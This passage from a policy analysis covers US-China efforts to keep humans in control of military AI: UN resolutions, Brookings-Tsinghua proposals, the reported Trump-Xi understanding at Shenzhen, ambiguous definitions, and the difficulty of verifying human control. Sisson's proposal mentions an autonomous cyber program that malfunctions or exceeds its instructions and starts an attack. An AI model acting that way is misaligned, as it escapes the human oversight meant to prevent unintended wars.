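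The US vote against the nuclear resolution looks odd, because the resolution demanded "human control and oversight" and the United States had already agreed with Xi that humans should control the launch decision. The United States may have objected because the resolution covered command and communication systems as a whole, where it may want to use AI for other tasks. The resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear states are wary of endorsing on other countries' terms. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon wants AI to make launch decisions.

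UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. But the resolution on autonomous weapons that a General Assembly committee approved in November 2025 warned of "an emerging arms race" and a lower threshold for conflict, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

Before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to negotiate "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but American and Russian opposition weakened the result, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States thus helped block a commitment to binding rules two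 days after Trump reportedly agreed with Xi to keep people involved in military decisions.

The Biden administration preferred voluntary promises. In February 2023 it launched a declaration on military AI, asking states to carry out legal reviews, test their systems, train their operators and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China did not endorse the declaration. An early draft also included a call for human control over nuclear weapons, but the administration removed it before the final version in November 2023.

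A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where China and the United States supported a general call to action. China did not sign the more detailed document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, and neither country signed the one from the February 2026 summit in Spain. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), written for an expert commission that grew out of the Hague summit, treats human control as an emerging norm. That norm is spreading without firm support from China or the United States.

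Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, accepted on 30 June 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for the time being. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He wanted China and the United States to discuss it first. In talks between the two, neither could blame a third country for refusing, but they would still have to agree on the thresholds.

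### Proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, two participants published proposals for limits that both governments could adopt.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could start such an attack by malfunctioning or exceeding its instructions. The victim might have minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate, and might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered it.

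Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. If a defensive program in one country reacted to suspicious traffic and damaged a network in the other, an official could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

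The hotline may not work in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An exchange between two automated cyber defences could be over in minutes, before those leaders had decided what to say.

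Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when The Straits Times reported on them. But Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. The Brazilian magazine Veja reported on 19 November, in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, that details of the channel were still to come.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to military AI. Bessent, who was with Trump at the start of the meeting, is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

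The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives his words. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The two differ in more than tone:

| | Bessent, 20 November | Xinhua, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Both presidents "agreed" | Xi said what both countries should do |
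| Subject | "Military decisions" and "major military actions" | AI safety risks in general |
| Role of people | "Always be involved" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Practical step | None | More communication and coordination |

Xinhua's sentence on AI does not mention weapons or armed forces. It also nearly repeats what Xi said at the White House in September, when he called for AI development to stay "always under human control", according to DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. The Chinese account therefore contains little sign of a new agreement in Shenzhen. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, since Chinese officials have asked for human control of weapons for years and would have had no reason to object.

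Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but in his speech to the summit he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The White House did not answer The Epoch Times' questions about the agreement before Frudd's report appeared. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Without a joint text, each government can later describe the agreement as it likes.

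Bessent said the limit had "nothing to do with competition", in which he wanted the United States to stay ahead. The two can be separate in principle, because rivals can race to build better AI and still refuse to let it start a war. Seven weeks before the meeting, Hegseth had announced his plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Peniston reported. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through foreign data centres. Neither step would clearly break the agreement, partly because the agreement is vague.

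### What counts as a major military action

Bessent described the limit in three inconsistent ways. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The broadest wording would bar a warship's gun from shooting down a missile unless a person took part in the decision, while the narrowest would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice to machines.

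The narrowest wording would require little. The opening assault of the war with Iran would have complied with it even if software had picked each of the thousand targets without review, because people ordered the assault. The strike on the school in Minab would also have complied.

"Major" is hard to define. A definition based on the number of deaths or targets would exclude some of the most dangerous cases. If an American drone shot down a Chinese patrol aircraft near Taiwan, it might kill only a few people and still start a war. Judging an action by its consequences would catch that case, but an operator cannot know the consequences in advance. The governments could instead list specific actions, such as attacks on nuclear forces, crewed ships or power grids. A list would be clearer, but both sides would have to reveal which targets they cared about most.

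The two governments also define "autonomous" differently. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 even if a supervisor can stop it, while China's five-trait definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop. The same drone could therefore violate the agreement under the American definition but not the Chinese one.

"Involved" may be the weakest word, because an officer who presses a button to approve a list of 200 targets is involved even without time to read it. Responding to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, has warned that in many systems the human role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". Tianjiao Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two armies cannot use the same phrase for different practices.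 The dialogue's participants have at least compiled parallel American and Chinese glossaries, which show where the terms differ.

### Why verification is difficult

Even with a precise limit, neither government could be sure the other was obeying it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos in satellite images, but such images don't show whether a drone contains targeting software or whether an operator has switched it on.

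Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who also responded to Sisson, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". The same software may run on civilian and military networks, so finding it proves little. Within the armed forces, a drone with AI may look exactly like one without it. An inspector could learn more by examining the code and the communications, but would also learn how to defeat the weapon, so each side would have good reason to refuse even if it was honest.

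A rule on human control is even harder to check than a ban on a type of weapon, because it concerns what a person did during an attack. A system could record who approved a target, how long they took and what they saw. But the state that keeps the records could alter them, and showing them to a rival would reveal its own intelligence sources.

In the game, what verification would have to achieve depends on c. When c is between 1 and 2, verification only has to make each side confident enough that the other is restraining. When c is below 1, a state would loosen even if it were certain that its rival would not, so an agreement needs a penalty. Suppose that c is 0.5, that inspectors would catch half of all violations, and that a state that is caught would lose 2 through sanctions or reduced trade. The expected penalty for loosening is then 1. Adding this to c gives 1.5, which puts both states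 in the middle range, where they can restrain if they trust each other.

The threat of retaliation could also keep both states restrained, because they face the same choice every year. With c at 0.5, a state that loosens alone gets 3.5 instead of 3 in the first year. If its rival then loosens permanently, the first state gets only 1.5 a year from then on. Loosening does not benefit the state if it values each year at least a quarter as much as the year before. But the rival can retaliate only if it discovers the violation, so a state that could hide it for ten years might well prefer to cheat.

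The Centre for European Policy's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* similarly calls for commitments that other countries can verify. Kahl thinks verifiable agreements on deployment may not be achievable, so he suggests smaller steps. The two militaries could notify each other before exercises with drone swarms and exchange documents on how they test AI, without sharing code. These steps could reduce the chance that one side mistakes an exercise or a malfunction for an attack, but they would not prove that either side was keeping humans in control.

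Kahl also proposes that both countries require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime. Such encounters are common in the western Pacific. Each side can usually see whether the other has fired, but would have to rely on the other's account of whether a person had authorised it.
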